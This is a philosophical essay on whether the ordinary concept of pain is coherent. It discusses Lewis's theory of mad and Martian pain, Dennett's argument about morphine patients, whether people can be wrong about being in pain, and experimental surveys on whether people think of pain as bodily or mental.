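Someone who wants to keep the ordinary concept could say that pain is normally awful and that people never meant more than that. The philosopher David Lewis developed a theory that allows for exceptions in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). He wanted it to count two strange characters, a madman and a Martian, as being in pain.

The madman is a human being who is in the same physical state as other people in pain, but in him the state is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics, and he has no wish to get rid of it. The Martian reacts to injury much as we do but has nothing like our nervous system. When he is in pain, cavities in his feet inflate.

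The madman is not in pain if pain is whatever state injuries cause and people try to escape, and the Martian is not in pain if pain is a particular state of the human nervous system. In *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, Peter Alward (2004) explains how Lewis combined the two ideas. A state is pain *for a population* if, with few exceptions, it has the usual causes and effects of pain whenever a member of the population is in it. An individual is in pain if they are in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is therefore in pain because he is in the state that has those causes and effects in other people, although it doesn't have them in him. The patients who lay still under curare were in pain for the same reason.

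This blocks Dennett's contradiction. If being awful is part of the usual role of pain, it follows only that pain is awful with few exceptions, and the pain of the patient on morphine may be one of them. In that case, the patient's belief that they are in pain is true, even though nothing awful is happening to them. Lewis (1983) points out in the postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that causing people to judge that they are in pain is also part of the role. So the incorrigibility claim could have exceptions as well, though removing the contradiction doesn't require any.

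Whether patients on morphine are like Lewis's madman depends on what the drug does. The madman is in the full state that plays the role of pain in human beings, but its causes and effects are unusual in him. Morphine might remove part of that state. If the state includes activity on the old low path of Dennett's chart, where morphine mainly acts, a patient on the drug may not be in it. Lewis's theory can therefore show that the concept of pain is consistent without settling whether this patient is in pain.

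Lewis insists that pain is a feeling, and that being pain is the same thing as feeling painful. The madman's state must therefore feel painful, even though he does nothing to avoid it. If "painful" implies "unpleasant", then on Lewis's theory a patient who really is in the pain state is undergoing something unpleasant, whatever they say about it. That would also remove the contradiction, but by rejecting Dennett's description of the patient instead of the claim that pain has to be unpleasant.

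Lewis adds in a footnote that we might also use "pain" for a disposition that sometimes causes felt pain. In that sense, the person at the cinema could truly say that the headache lasted all evening even if they felt nothing during the film.

### Choosing the population

The theory works only if we can tell which population is appropriate. Lewis gave four criteria. The population should be the human one, since "pain" is our word; it should contain the individual; the individual should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. He seems to have thought that the appropriate population is the one that meets the most criteria. Alward counts the criteria and finds that this rule fails for a mad Martian, whose feet inflate without any of the usual causes and effects.

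| Individual | Population | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian | Martians | contains him, he is unexceptional, natural kind |
| | Humans | human, natural kind |
| Human madman | Humans | human, contains him, natural kind |
| | Mad humans | contains him, he is unexceptional |
| Mad Martian | Martians | contains him, natural kind |
| | Humans | human, natural kind |
| | Mad Martians | contains him, he is unexceptional |

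The ordinary Martian and the human madman come out as Lewis wanted, but three populations tie for the mad Martian. Alward considers giving less weight to being human and to being unexceptional. Even then, being human would have to count for more than being unexceptional to place the madman among humans rather than in a wider biological group where his odd state is normal. For an intelligent robot, the order would have to be reversed, or humans would be as appropriate a population for it as robots of the same design.

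None of this seriously weakens Lewis's treatment of the morphine patient. Humans meet three of his criteria for the population relevant to that patient, while people on morphine meet at most two. The difficult cases are Martians and robots, and Dennett's contradiction doesn't depend on either.

Edward Elliott raises a more general objection in *Of Mice and Madmen*. If "with few exceptions" is statistical, one person barely affects what is typical of a large population. Swapping a resident of Los Angeles for a New Yorker two feet taller would change the average height in Los Angeles by about 150 nanometres. We can define a contrived state that George is in whenever his feet are cold, and that everybody else is in whenever they are in the ordinary pain state. Because George is only one person among billions, this state has the usual causes and effects of pain in the human population, with few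 exceptions. It therefore seems to qualify as pain, and George would then be in pain whenever his feet are cold. The same method could make anyone count as being in pain, or in pleasure, at any time.

Elliott treats this as a problem of detail rather than a refutation of Lewis's general approach. He discusses possible repairs, including one that favors more natural states over contrived ones. That seems reasonable, since George's state was devised only as a counterexample to the theory.

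A harder objection to dismiss is that whether I am in pain should not depend on other people. If everyone else took morphine from birth, the state I am in when I burn my finger might no longer have its usual effects in most human beings. On Lewis's theory, that state might then no longer be pain for human beings, even though nothing in me had changed.

### "Normally" in place of "essentially"

Dennett would probably answer that anyone who replaces "essentially awful" with "normally awful" has already changed the concept. He recommends much the same change himself, since he would leave brain scientists to find the states that "normally produce all the normal effects". His proposal is very close to Lewis's theory, except that Dennett wants to replace the ordinary concept, while Lewis offers his theory as an account of what people already mean by "pain".

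Dennett points out that people think of being in pain as a brute fact, which no theorist gets to decide. On his own proposal, scientists could one day tell us whether masochists enjoy pain, but the discovery would rest on "a somewhat arbitrary decision about what pain is". Lewis's theory involves similar decisions about how to weigh the criteria for a population. If the brute-fact intuition is part of the ordinary concept, Lewis has given up part of that concept, which is a reason to call his theory a replacement. But this objection is separate from the one about awfulness, and the intuition may not extend to cases most people have never had to consider, such as mad Martians.

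When applied to awfulness, the answer is weak if the ordinary concept is taken to require that every pain be awful. People who call a paper cut painful never meant that it was awful, so adding "normally" takes nothing away from what they meant. The answer is stronger if the concept is taken to require that every pain be at least slightly unpleasant, because counterexamples to this are rarer and all of them are open to dispute. Even so, someone who has never thought about exceptions has not ruled them out. A child who says that birds fly can learn about penguins without getting a new concept of a bird. Surveys could partly settle whether people would accept a pain that is not unpleasant as the same sort of exception. Dennett also accepts that a slight revision need not destroy an ordinary concept, so he has to show that this revision is larger. His evidence is that people find it intuitive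 that pain is awful, but they could find it just as intuitive if pain were awful only most of the time.

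## Whether one can be wrong about being in pain

Someone who thinks every pain must be awful can avoid Dennett's contradiction by saying that the patient on morphine is wrong about being in pain. Many people find this harder to accept than a pain that is not awful. A dentist can tell someone they are wrong about having an infected tooth, but it would be strange to tell them they are wrong about having a toothache.

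### Three claims about access to pain

Philosophers have defended three claims that might explain why this seems strange. As before, B is the statement that the patient believes they are in pain, and P is the statement that they are in pain. K is the statement that they know they are in pain, and F is the statement that it feels to them as if they are in pain.

- The incorrigibility claim is that believing one is in pain guarantees pain: □(B → P).
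- The self-intimation claim is that being in pain guarantees knowing it: □(P → K).
- The no-gap claim is that there is no difference between seeming to feel pain and feeling it: □(F ↔ P).

All three claims are about pain as an experience. If "pain" meant damage in a body part, a person who feels pain in a missing foot would be an obvious counterexample to the incorrigibility claim.

The philosopher Langland-Hassan, in *Pain and Incorrigibility*, points out that the self-intimation claim leaves room for false alarms. Even if everyone with a pain knew about it, some people without a pain might believe that they had one. Conversely, beliefs about pain might always be true although some pains came and went without anyone forming a belief about them. (Langland-Hassan also counts the belief that one is *not* in pain as incorrigible, but Dennett's argument doesn't need this.)

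Much of the debate about unnoticed pain therefore has no bearing on the morphine patients. David Rosenthal describes people who favour one leg as they walk and notice a mild pain only when someone asks what is wrong. Timothy Williamson argues that there are borderline cases in which a person can't know whether they are in pain, so being in pain can't guarantee knowing it. Both arguments challenge the self-intimation claim. Dennett's derivation goes from believing that one is in pain to being in pain, and from there to something awful, so it would still be valid if half of all pains went unnoticed.

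It is easy to confuse the incorrigibility claim with the no-gap claim. Saul Kripke wrote in *Naming and Necessity* that anyone in the same epistemic situation as a person with a pain has a pain. Dennett says in a footnote that he used to think this committed Kripke to the incorrigibility claim. Kripke denied it at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in December 1974, which left Dennett unsure what Kripke meant by an "epistemic situation". Kripke may have meant how things feel, since he also says that we pick out pain by its "immediate phenomenological quality". On this reading, whatever feels like pain is pain, but someone could still believe they were in pain when nothing felt like pain to them.

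### From seeming to being

The incorrigibility claim follows from the no-gap claim only if we add the premise □(B → F), that necessarily, anyone who believes they are in pain also feels as if they are. Langland-Hassan shows how the word "appears" can make it easy to overlook the need for this premise. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The lines appear unequal to this person in one sense, but they appear equal in the sense that the person believes they are equal.

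One argument for incorrigibility is that if you believe you are in pain, it appears to you that you are, and if it appears to you that you are in pain, you are. If "appears" means that you believe you are in pain, the first step is trivial, but the second is the incorrigibility claim itself. If it means that you feel pain, the second step is plausible, but the first is true only if nobody can believe they are in pain without feeling it. The patient on morphine may be a counterexample.

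The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the inference more carefully, applying it only to beliefs that people base on feeling pain. Those beliefs cannot be wrong, but only because a person has to be in pain to form them this way.

### Other arguments for incorrigibility

Believing that one is in pain might sometimes cause pain, but this wouldn't save the incorrigibility claim, which allows no exceptions. Langland-Hassan imagines a dental patient who dreads the drill and cries out although the tooth no longer has a nerve. Perhaps the fear did produce a pain, but beliefs don't have enough power over sensations to do this every time, as the two lines show.

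Some philosophers hold that certain concepts contain a sample of the experience they stand for. If thinking "I am in pain" involved a faint pain, the thought could never be false. But then anyone who thought "I am not in pain" would be wrong. Most people can also read about toothache without feeling one. Langland-Hassan concludes that this idea could at best rule out error in beliefs that use a special concept of pain. We would then have to find out whether patients on morphine use that concept or the everyday one.

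In *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, Goldstick (2023) argues that a belief that one is in pain and the pain itself can be the same state. For Goldstick, a pain is a sensation that a person locates somewhere in the body and wants to be rid of, and wanting something is roughly being disposed to take steps to get it. Someone who believes that they want relief will also take steps to get it, even if the belief is ill founded. The belief therefore disposes them to act as the desire would, so it can count as a desire itself.

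This argument covers only immediate beliefs, so it allows for a wounded soldier who feels nothing but is persuaded by his doctors, with a story about his nerves, that he "really" is in pain. But people can believe that they want something without doing anything about it. Someone may believe she wants to play the piano, for example, and never play the one she owns. Goldstick also says that pain consists of both a sensation and a desire for relief, so even a belief that always amounted to the desire would not supply the sensation. He concludes only that the word "pain" is loose enough to have *some* senses in which nobody can be immediately wrong about being in pain.

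Langland-Hassan thinks the best case for incorrigibility is that a sensation becomes a pain when the person judges it unpleasant. Two people might walk towards a fire with sensations of heat that match at every step, yet one says "ow" while the other still finds the heat cosy. It seems fussy to insist that one of them is mistaken. We could say instead that only the first person is in pain, because only they judge the heat unpleasant. To allow for a headache that someone never stops to assess, we could say that a sensation is a pain if the person *would* judge it unpleasant on attending to it.

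An obvious objection is that people judge nausea unpleasant without thinking it is a pain. Langland-Hassan replies that nausea might be a kind of pain, since throbbing, stabbing and burning pains have little in common apart from being unpleasant and a sign that something is wrong in the body. This stretches the word "pain" rather far, since a nurse who asks about pain and hears "no, just nausea" doesn't think the patient has contradicted themselves.

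The proposal also helps less with Dennett's contradiction than it seems to. It makes pain depend on *judging* a sensation unpleasant, which Langland-Hassan distinguishes from the sensation being unpleasant in itself. If people can get this judgment wrong, someone could be in pain while feeling nothing unpleasant, and the awfulness claim would be false. To keep both claims, we would have to add that nobody can be wrong about whether a sensation is unpleasant, which is no easier to defend than the same claim about pain.

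### Ice, itches and hypnosis

In a well-known example, a blindfolded student at an initiation ceremony expects a red-hot poker on the neck. Someone touches the student's neck with ice instead, and the student screams. For a moment the student apparently believes they are in pain, when all they feel is cold.

A defender of the incorrigibility claim can reply that the scream may be a fright reaction that comes before any belief, that the expectation may have caused a short burst of real pain, or that the ice itself may hurt a little. None of these replies is silly, but the defender needs at least one of them to be true in every possible case of this kind, and that is hard to believe.

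People may also be wrong about being in pain in more ordinary cases. A toddler who falls over may howl until a parent says "you're not hurt, you just got a fright", and sometimes the parent seems to be right. Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Goldstick quotes, mentions that people confuse mild pains with itches and tingles. He also wonders whether some patients with psychosomatic pain sincerely believe they are in pain when they aren't. Langland-Hassan adds that if people can mistake a throbbing pain for a burning one, they might also mistake a fierce itch for a sharp pain. A dental patient could mistake the combination of fear and pressure from the drill for pain.

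These cases make it very likely that the incorrigibility claim is false as it stands. But Dennett's problem remains, because the claim is easy to repair. The mistakes are brief, or happen when people are frightened, or concern sensations so faint that it hardly matters what we call them. Schwitzgebel himself admits that it is hard to be badly wrong about really vivid pains. So one could say instead that a person can't be wrong about being in *intense* pain if they are calm and have had time to attend to it. But many patients on morphine are calm, have had hours to attend to their pain, and say that it is intense. The repaired claim therefore still contradicts the awfulness claim, by the same four-line argument.

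Hypnosis might cause a lasting mistake about being in pain. In Dennett's wrist example, the hypnotised person may be in pain, may only believe they are, or may have neither the pain nor the belief and merely act as if they did. Dennett reports that hypnotically induced "pain" does not change the electrical resistance of the palms as pain normally does, though it may be indistinguishable otherwise. But the lack of this reaction is weak evidence that someone who nurses a wrist and asks for aspirin feels no pain.

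Delusions are a better reason to expect lasting mistakes. Langland-Hassan points out that some people with schizophrenia believe another person has put thoughts into their minds. If people can sincerely hold beliefs this strange, there is little reason to think a false belief about pain is impossible. The comparison doesn't extend easily to patients on morphine, who mostly show no sign of being deluded about anything else.

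### The heroic line

To keep both claims, one can deny that the patient believes they are in pain. Dennett sets out this "heroic line" roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can believe that they are in pain without understanding the concept of pain.
2. Anyone who understands the concept believes that pains are awful.
3. So nobody believes that they are in pain unless they believe that they are experiencing something awful.
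4. Nobody can be wrong about their own experience, so anyone who believes that they are experiencing something awful is experiencing it.
5. So anyone who believes that they are in pain is undergoing something awful.

On this view the contradiction never arises, because nobody could believe they were in pain unless something awful was happening to them. Patients who call their pain intense but not awful would therefore not believe what they are saying.

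The second step is doubtful. Richard Hall, who argued that pains are not necessarily unpleasant, presumably had toothaches and believed that he had them. If understanding the concept requires believing that every pain is awful, Hall didn't understand it and never believed that he was in pain. A defender could say that Hall did believe all pains are awful, despite what he wrote, but then he would be as unaware of his own beliefs as the patients are supposed to be of theirs. The fourth step is also stronger than the incorrigibility claim, since it covers all experience.

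Dennett worries that someone who held this view, when asked whether they were in pain, would have to answer that they are if they believe they are, but "who knows if my apparent belief is a genuine belief?" On this view, the patients would only believe that they believed they were in pain.

People do misjudge their own beliefs. A man may sincerely say that he thinks his neighbour's dog is harmless and still cross the street whenever he sees it. A defender of incorrigibility can therefore reasonably accept that people sometimes misjudge whether they believe they are in pain. But the incorrigibility claim was attractive because it seemed to give people certainty about their own pains. If only genuine beliefs about pain are guaranteed to be true, and people can't tell which of their beliefs are genuine, they don't have that certainty.

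Langland-Hassan suggests a similar view that doesn't require people to have any opinion about pain in general. We usually identify a belief by its causes and effects. Perhaps believing that one is in intense pain necessarily causes anxiety and distress. If so, a state that leaves someone untroubled isn't that belief. Goldstick's argument supports the same conclusion, because Goldstick identifies the belief with a desire that a patient lacks if they want nothing done about the sensation.

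But beliefs can lose some of their usual effects and still be beliefs. Believing that the house is on fire normally frightens people, but someone who has taken a strong sedative may believe it, tell the firefighters and feel calm. A patient on morphine can likewise tell the nurse about the pain, say where it is and remember it the next day. The lack of distress is a weak reason to deny that the patient believes they are in pain when so many of the belief's other usual effects are present.

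### Whether the patients still understand the word

Dennett presumes that these patients knew English well before their treatment, including the word "pain". They don't seem to be merely repeating the word, and they rank their pains as more or less intense. He grants that they don't understand it as some theories say they should, but says that describing them in those theories' terms would beg the question.

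An old report on lobotomy supports this somewhat. Hawkes and Gotten (1948), whom Goldstick quotes, questioned ten dying patients after the operation. All ten indicated that they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. Patients who had stopped understanding the question would be unlikely to all give the same answer. However, they were being asked about something that everyone around them already called a pain.

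This evidence is much weaker for pain asymbolia. Anna H. had aphasia, so we cannot assume that she still understood the word "pain" as she had before. The few patients who may really have had pain without unpleasantness are therefore among those whose understanding of the word is most in doubt.

Consistent rankings show that patients are keeping track of something, but it may not be everything they used to call pain. They might go by location and quality alone, and call a sensation a pain because it is in the same hip as yesterday and still burns. Or they may call it a pain because they remember that it was one before the injection. Memory can't be the whole explanation when the stimulus is new, as it was each time the doctors pricked Anna H., but it could easily matter on a surgical ward.

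However, this would not show that patients lack the belief that they are in pain. A colour-blind driver may tell the red traffic light from the green one by its position. He knows what "red" means and believes that the top light is red, although he lacks the experience on which other drivers rely. If an electrician swapped the lamps, the driver would still believe that the top light was red, but he would be wrong. Similarly, patients who judge by location and quality may believe that they are in pain and be wrong. This possibility counts against the incorrigibility claim but does not support the heroic line.

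Goldstick's restricted version of incorrigibility covers only immediate beliefs, so it might survive if patients infer that they are in pain from what they remember or from where it burns. But nobody has shown that they infer anything. Dennett imagines himself reporting pain after treatment for a low pain threshold, and says that nothing shows him that he is in pain and that this is simply how he wants to describe it. Patients on morphine may well say the same.

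### Whether a weaker authority is enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conee's *A defense of pain* (1984) and Kaufman (1985) both reply to Dennett that the claims he sets against each other are not part of the common-sense concept. Kaufman also argues that if the concept did include them, it was wrong. The entry suggests that the claim that people are essentially authoritative about their pains could then also be weakened to "normally". It adds that the dissociations reveal a complexity in pain that people miss in casual introspection. This counts against complete authority over what one's pains are like, but someone can be wrong about the parts of a pain and still be right that they have one.

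Langland-Hassan was initially highly sceptical that people are incorrigible about any of their mental states, but was surprised to find a reasonable case that they are incorrigible about pain. Langland-Hassan acknowledges that the case is not conclusive. If someone judges that they are in an unpleasant state but has none of the sensory or affective components of pain, the judgment could reasonably count as a mistake. And perhaps no component is essential to pain, in which case there is no reason to give this judgment a special status.

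People can have authority about their own pains even if they can be wrong about them. Their beliefs about their pains may almost always be true, though not necessarily true. Or nobody else may ever be in a position to correct them, even when they are wrong. Some philosophers use "incorrigible" in this second sense, which Langland-Hassan sets aside because it is compatible with error. Dennett leaves room for a weaker authority than either of these. He writes that what people want to say about their pains counts for something but not for everything, and that nobody has to accept the reports of patients on morphine.

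Any of these would remove the contradiction, because a belief that is nearly always true can still be false when nothing awful is happening. They also fit much of what people do. Doctors ask patients where it hurts and how much, and hardly ever dispute the answer, but this requires only that patients are far more reliable about their pains than anyone else. A parent who tells a toddler that it was only a fright isn't contradicting common sense, although the parent may be comforting the child more than correcting them.

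Accepting that a toddler can be wrong for a moment about being in pain is a small concession. Keeping the awfulness claim requires the much larger concession that alert adults can be wrong for hours about whether they are in intense pain, and that a great many of them make this mistake after taking the same drug. Such mistakes are possible if people have a weaker authority about their own pain, but they would be unlike ordinary mistakes about pain. It seems easier to accept that these patients have a pain that is not awful.

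## What ordinary speakers mean by pain

Dennett objects to the concept of pain that people already have, so his argument works only if ordinary speakers hold both the incorrigibility claim and the awfulness claim, or at least talk in ways that commit them to both. He relied on his own sense of English to show that they do. Several philosophers and psychologists have since asked ordinary speakers how they think about pain.

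### A pain in the foot

"There is a pain in my foot" sounds like "There is a stone in my shoe". Taken at face value, it locates the pain in a body part, where a doctor might look for it. But people also say "I'm in pain", which describes a person, and "I don't feel any pain now", which normally means that there isn't any. These sentences suggest that pain is an experience. The two ways of talking conflict, because feet don't have experiences, and an experience is in the head if it is anywhere. The philosopher Christopher Hill calls this conflict the "paradox of pain".

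This conflict differs from Dennett's but bears on his argument. A person can easily be wrong about the state of their foot, and the foot can be in a bad state while the person feels nothing. So anyone who thinks of pain purely as a state of the body should reject both the incorrigibility claim and the awfulness claim. Philosophers have mostly assumed that ordinary people think of pain as an experience. *Unfelt pain* (Reuter and Sytsma 2018) quotes several who write this way, including Dennett, who says in another book that "Pains are feelings, felt by people, and they hurt."

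Researchers can test whether people think of pain as a state of the body or as an experience. If pain is a state of the body, someone could have a pain without feeling it, or seem to feel one that isn't there. If pain is an experience, neither should be possible.

### Surveys that point to the body

In *Dennett's Theory of the Folk Theory of Consciousness*, Justin Sytsma (2010) asked 35 people whether conjoined twins who share the lower half of their body feel the same pain when they kick a rock and both shout "Ouch!" On a scale from 1 (clearly the same pain) to 7 (clearly different pains), the average answer was 3.29. The average was 5.4 for two students who kicked a rock with their legs tied together for a three-legged race. Sytsma concluded that people count pains by counting injured body parts rather than minds. If people thought of pain as an experience, we would expect them to count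 two pains in the twins' case, since each twin presumably has his own experience.

In a later experiment, Sytsma described a woman who loses a hand, gets a replacement and then injures the new one. People were more likely to say that she felt pain if the new hand was soft and fleshy than if it was hard and metallic. This also fits the bodily idea, though they may just have assumed that a metal hand has no nerves.

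Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma (2014) tested whether people think someone can hallucinate a pain. Participants read about Jenny, who is trying a new antidepressant that may have strange side effects. As she walks down the street, it suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. Almost two-thirds (64.5%) said she might merely have hallucinated the pain. In other surveys, more than 80% accepted that people can have illusions about how intense a pain is, and more than 70% accepted that people can have illusions about where it is.

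The Jenny survey bears more directly on the incorrigibility claim than the others do. If it feels to Jenny as if there is a pain in her ankle, she probably believes there is one, and most people accept that she could be wrong. But "hallucinated the pain" might also mean that the drug caused the pain and nothing was wrong with her ankle. Someone who understood the question that way could answer yes and still think Jenny was really in pain.

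Reuter and Sytsma then ran 17 studies of unfelt pain with more than 1,600 English speakers who had little or no training in philosophy. In one story, Sally burns her hand at work and takes a painkiller. When the doctor pushes on the hand, she shrugs and says it doesn't hurt. The next morning, after the pill has worn off, the doctor pushes again and she shouts "Ouch!" Participants had to say whether there was a pain in her hand during the first examination.

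Other stories were about wounded soldiers. Hill had written that everyone he asked found it absurd that a soldier who feels nothing might have a severe pain, but Reuter and Sytsma got quite different answers.

| Case | People asked | Said there was a pain |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patient absorbed in a film, book or conversation | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally after the painkiller, in three wordings | 67, 88 and 156 | 67.2%, 62.5% and 70.5% |
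| George Orwell, shot in Spain, before his broken arm began to hurt | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel their wounds only after the battle | 57 | 70.2% |
| Greg, a soldier who dies before he feels his wound | 97 | 67.0% |

Reuter and Sytsma included the case of Greg, who never feels his wound, because people might assume that a pain someone feels on Monday and again on Tuesday must have lasted through the night. Two-thirds of the participants still said that Greg had a pain.

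These answers conflict with the awfulness claim, because if Sally has a pain she doesn't feel, it is not awful to her. But Dennett could easily restrict his claims to felt pains, and say that anyone who believes they feel a pain does feel one, and that every felt pain is awful. Patients on morphine say they still feel their pain, so they are as much a problem for the restricted claims as for the original ones. We can't tell from the answers about Sally and Greg whether people accept either restricted claim.

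Reuter and Sytsma tentatively conclude that most people think of pains as states of the body. They acknowledge that their results also fit the view that pains are mental states that can be unconscious. Goldberg, Reuter and Sytsma (2022), in *The History of the Concept of Pain*, argue that experts, who define pain as an experience, have moved away from how laypeople think of it.

### Objections to the questions

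The psychologists and philosophers who have replied to these surveys accept that people sometimes think of pain as bodily. Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, deny that people always do, and they object to the wording of some of the questions. For example, Sytsma and his collaborators asked people whether the pain of a stubbed toe is in their mind. "It's in your mind" usually suggests that you are making it up, so people may say no even if they think of pain as an experience. It would also be strange to ask whether someone's desire for a new bike is in their mind, even though a desire is a mental state.

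The same worry applies to *Where is your pain*, in which Kim, Poth and colleagues (2016) asked Americans and South Koreans about pains that people feel in one place although the damage is in another. Large majorities in both countries located the pain in the body, and only small minorities located it in the mind. But the worry doesn't apply to the answers about Sally and the soldiers, because those questions did not mention the mind.

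Borg and colleagues also point out that many of the average answers are close to the middle of the scale. If people counted pains by counting injured legs, the three-legged race should have been easy, with two injured legs and so two pains. An average of 5.4 out of 7 suggests that they were rather unsure how to count pains. An average near the middle could also mean that some people were sure of one answer and others of the opposite. Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power* that people may differ in this way, with some tending to think of pain as bodily and others as mental.

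Nearly all the stories are about sudden injuries, which draw attention to a body part. Someone with fibromyalgia, whose pain may move around the body or have no definite location, might think of pain differently.

### Stories that point to the mind

Salomons, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Is Pain "All in your Mind"?*, first repeated four of Sytsma's questions with 96 people recruited online. They got similar answers, although responses were almost exactly neutral overall on whether there is still pain in an injured leg when the injured person isn't aware of it.

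They then gave 82 other people eight new stories in which injury or feeling occurs without the other. They reported the answers on a scale from 1 (most bodily) to 7 (most mental). The average for every story was on the mental side, between 5.04 and 6.41.

In one story, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain, and the patient cries out and reports pain although nothing has changed in the rest of the body. People tended to agree that the patient has pain (5.07). In another, conjoined twins Adam and Zed kick a rock with a leg they share. Adam says it hurts, and Zed insists it doesn't. Most people thought Zed had no pain (6.41). If pain were simply a state of the leg, Zed would have it too, because the leg is as much his as Adam's.

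Maya, a skater, injures her wrist badly but says afterwards that it never hurt. People mostly denied that she had pain from the injury (5.84). Yet two-thirds of the people who read about Greg the soldier, whose situation is nearly the same, said that he had a pain.

The wording probably explains much of the difference, because each team seems to have written a story that favours its own conclusion. Greg's story begins with other soldiers who feel severe pain once the battle is over, which suggests that the pain was already there. The participants could also choose the answer that he "had a pain but didn't feel it", which makes an unfelt pain sound normal. Maya says that her wrist "was never actually painful", which almost answers the question for the reader. Salomons and colleagues asked whether she was aware of pain before they asked whether she had it, so that people would not confuse the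 two questions, but this doesn't undo the effect of what Maya says.

Reuter's narrower objection to Salomons and colleagues was that "is in pain" encourages people to think of an experience, while "has pain" does not. They replied that one of their stories with "have pain" got more strongly mental answers (5.71) than the one with "is in pain" (5.04). This is a fair reply, but the stories also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the phrase makes no difference.

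In a third experiment, 108 people read three bodily stories and three mental ones together. Their answers to the mental stories moved towards the middle of the scale but stayed on the mental side, while their answers to the bodily stories hardly changed. Salomons and colleagues think it more likely that the mental answers moved because they had been further from the middle to begin with than because reading about injured legs made people more doubtful about pains without injuries. They also admit that a single scale from bodily to mental gives people no way to say that a pain is both.

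### One concept or two

Borg and colleagues call their view "polyeidic", meaning "many ideas". They hold that people share one concept of pain with several dimensions. People can think of a pain as more bodily or more mental, as public or private, as conscious or unconscious, and as aversive or not. The situation influences which idea they use. For example, a scan of a broken ankle brings the bodily idea to mind, and a question about how someone feels brings the mental one.

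Michelle Liu thinks there are two concepts of pain. In *Pain, paradox and polysemy* (2021), she argues that pain words have two related meanings, one for a state of a body part and one for a state of a person. Her evidence is that sentences sound odd when they use one word in two meanings at once. "Tom and his student card expired" sounds like a joke, because "expired" means that Tom died and that the card became invalid. Similarly, "Tom and Lisa are aching" sounds fine, but "Tom's hands and Lisa are aching" does not.

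Liu asked English speakers to rate such sentences from 1 (definitely not odd) to 7 (definitely odd). Sentences that joined a person with a body part averaged 6.03, compared with 2.75 for sentences that joined two people or two body parts. She thinks "pain" is probably ambiguous too, since we can say "I am in pain" but not "My leg is in pain".

Sentences that compare a whole person with a body part may sound odd whether or not they mention pain. In *The Polysemy View of Pain*, Liu tested this with sentences such as "Max is tattooed and so is Shaun's arm". Their average oddness rating was 3.80, while similar sentences about hurting, aching and being sore averaged 5.02, so pain words do add to the oddness. But in a separate survey, sentences that compared like with like averaged only 2.15, which suggests that much of the oddness has nothing to do with pain.

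She also looks at other languages, because an ambiguous word often has a different translation for each meaning. In German, a leg "tut weh" but a person "hat Schmerzen", whereas Mandarin speakers use the same word for both.

Liu objects that, on Borg and colleagues' view, two people could disagree about every dimension of pain and still share the concept. A person who thought of pains as unconscious bodily states that nobody minds would hardly seem to have our concept of pain. The objection is reasonable, but the surveys can't show which view is right. If people call Sally's burned hand a pain and deny that Maya had one, they may be using two meanings of the word or drawing on two sides of one idea.

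### Whether a felt pain has to be unpleasant

Dennett's argument depends on people who feel a pain but don't find it awful. No one appears to have published a survey asking ordinary speakers whether such a person, on morphine or with asymbolia, is in pain, or asking them directly whether a pain that someone feels must be unpleasant. Borg and colleagues write that people allow for pains that are not aversive, as in masochism, and for pains that don't motivate, as in asymbolia, but cite no survey for this. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine attributes the opposite view, that pain is essentially unpleasant, to common sense.

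Reuter and Sytsma's questions about hurting are the closest to this issue. They asked 264 people to choose one of four statements. 41.3% chose "all pains hurt", 18.9% "most", 38.6% "some" and 1.1% "no pains hurt". So most people rejected the claim that all pains hurt, although it was the most common answer.

Reuter and Sytsma suspected that some of those who chose "all" meant only that every pain hurts at some point, just as "all chefs cook" is true even while a chef is asleep. When they asked 155 people how much of the time a pain hurts, only 12.9% said all of the time. In a further survey of 51 people, 90.2% said a person can have a pain that doesn't hurt for a while, and 86.3% said they had had one.

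These answers are weaker evidence against the awfulness claim than they appear, because the participants could have been thinking of a bad back that stops hurting when they lie down. They could call that a pain without believing that they could *feel* a pain that didn't hurt. The question whether all pains hurt is closer to what Dennett needs, but people who answer "most" or "some" could also have unfelt pains in mind.

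A different method gives some support to the claim that felt pains are unpleasant. In *Pain Linguistics*, Coninx, Willemsen and Reuter (2022) used linguistic tests to work out what people communicate when they report their own pain. Such tests include checking whether a speaker can deny, without contradiction, something that a sentence seems to convey. The results suggest that a pain report conveys both an unpleasant feeling and a disruptive state of the body. In *An Experimental-Linguistic Study of the Folk Concept of Pain*, they treat both as part of what "I have a pain in my arm" means, so the sentence would be false if either were missing.

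This needn't conflict with the answers about Sally, because people normally report a pain when they feel it. If Coninx and colleagues are right, a patient who says "I have a pain in my hip, but it isn't unpleasant at all" contradicts themselves. A defender of the awfulness claim would expect roughly this, at least if the claim requires only slight unpleasantness.

But the same result would imply that an amputee who reports a pain in a missing foot says something false, unless the disruption can be elsewhere, such as in the nerves of the stump. The tests may detect what listeners confidently assume about a normal pain, as well as what the word strictly means. They also don't support the stronger claim that every pain is awful.

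The evidence that ordinary speakers hold the incorrigibility claim is no better. Most participants thought Jenny could be wrong about her ankle. Reuter and Sytsma note that people usually treat others as the authority on their own pains and rarely challenge them, but this habit is equally consistent with believing that people are usually, but not always, right about their own pains.

### Books and pains

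If people do have both a bodily and a mental idea of pain, that wouldn't by itself make their concept incoherent. The word "book" can refer to an object or to a text. We can say that a book weighs a kilo and that it exists in twenty languages, though the first is true of the object and the second of the text. This doesn't confuse people, because they can tell from the context which one someone means, and they know that burning one copy of a novel doesn't destroy the novel.

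People can even use both meanings of "book" in one sentence, as in Liu's example of a book that is "still relevant though yellowed with age". She thinks pain words don't work this way, since "Kate's leg and John are hurting" sounds wrong. If she is right, the two ideas of pain are more separate than the two ideas of a book. A contradiction is then less likely, because nobody applies both ideas of pain to the same thing at once.

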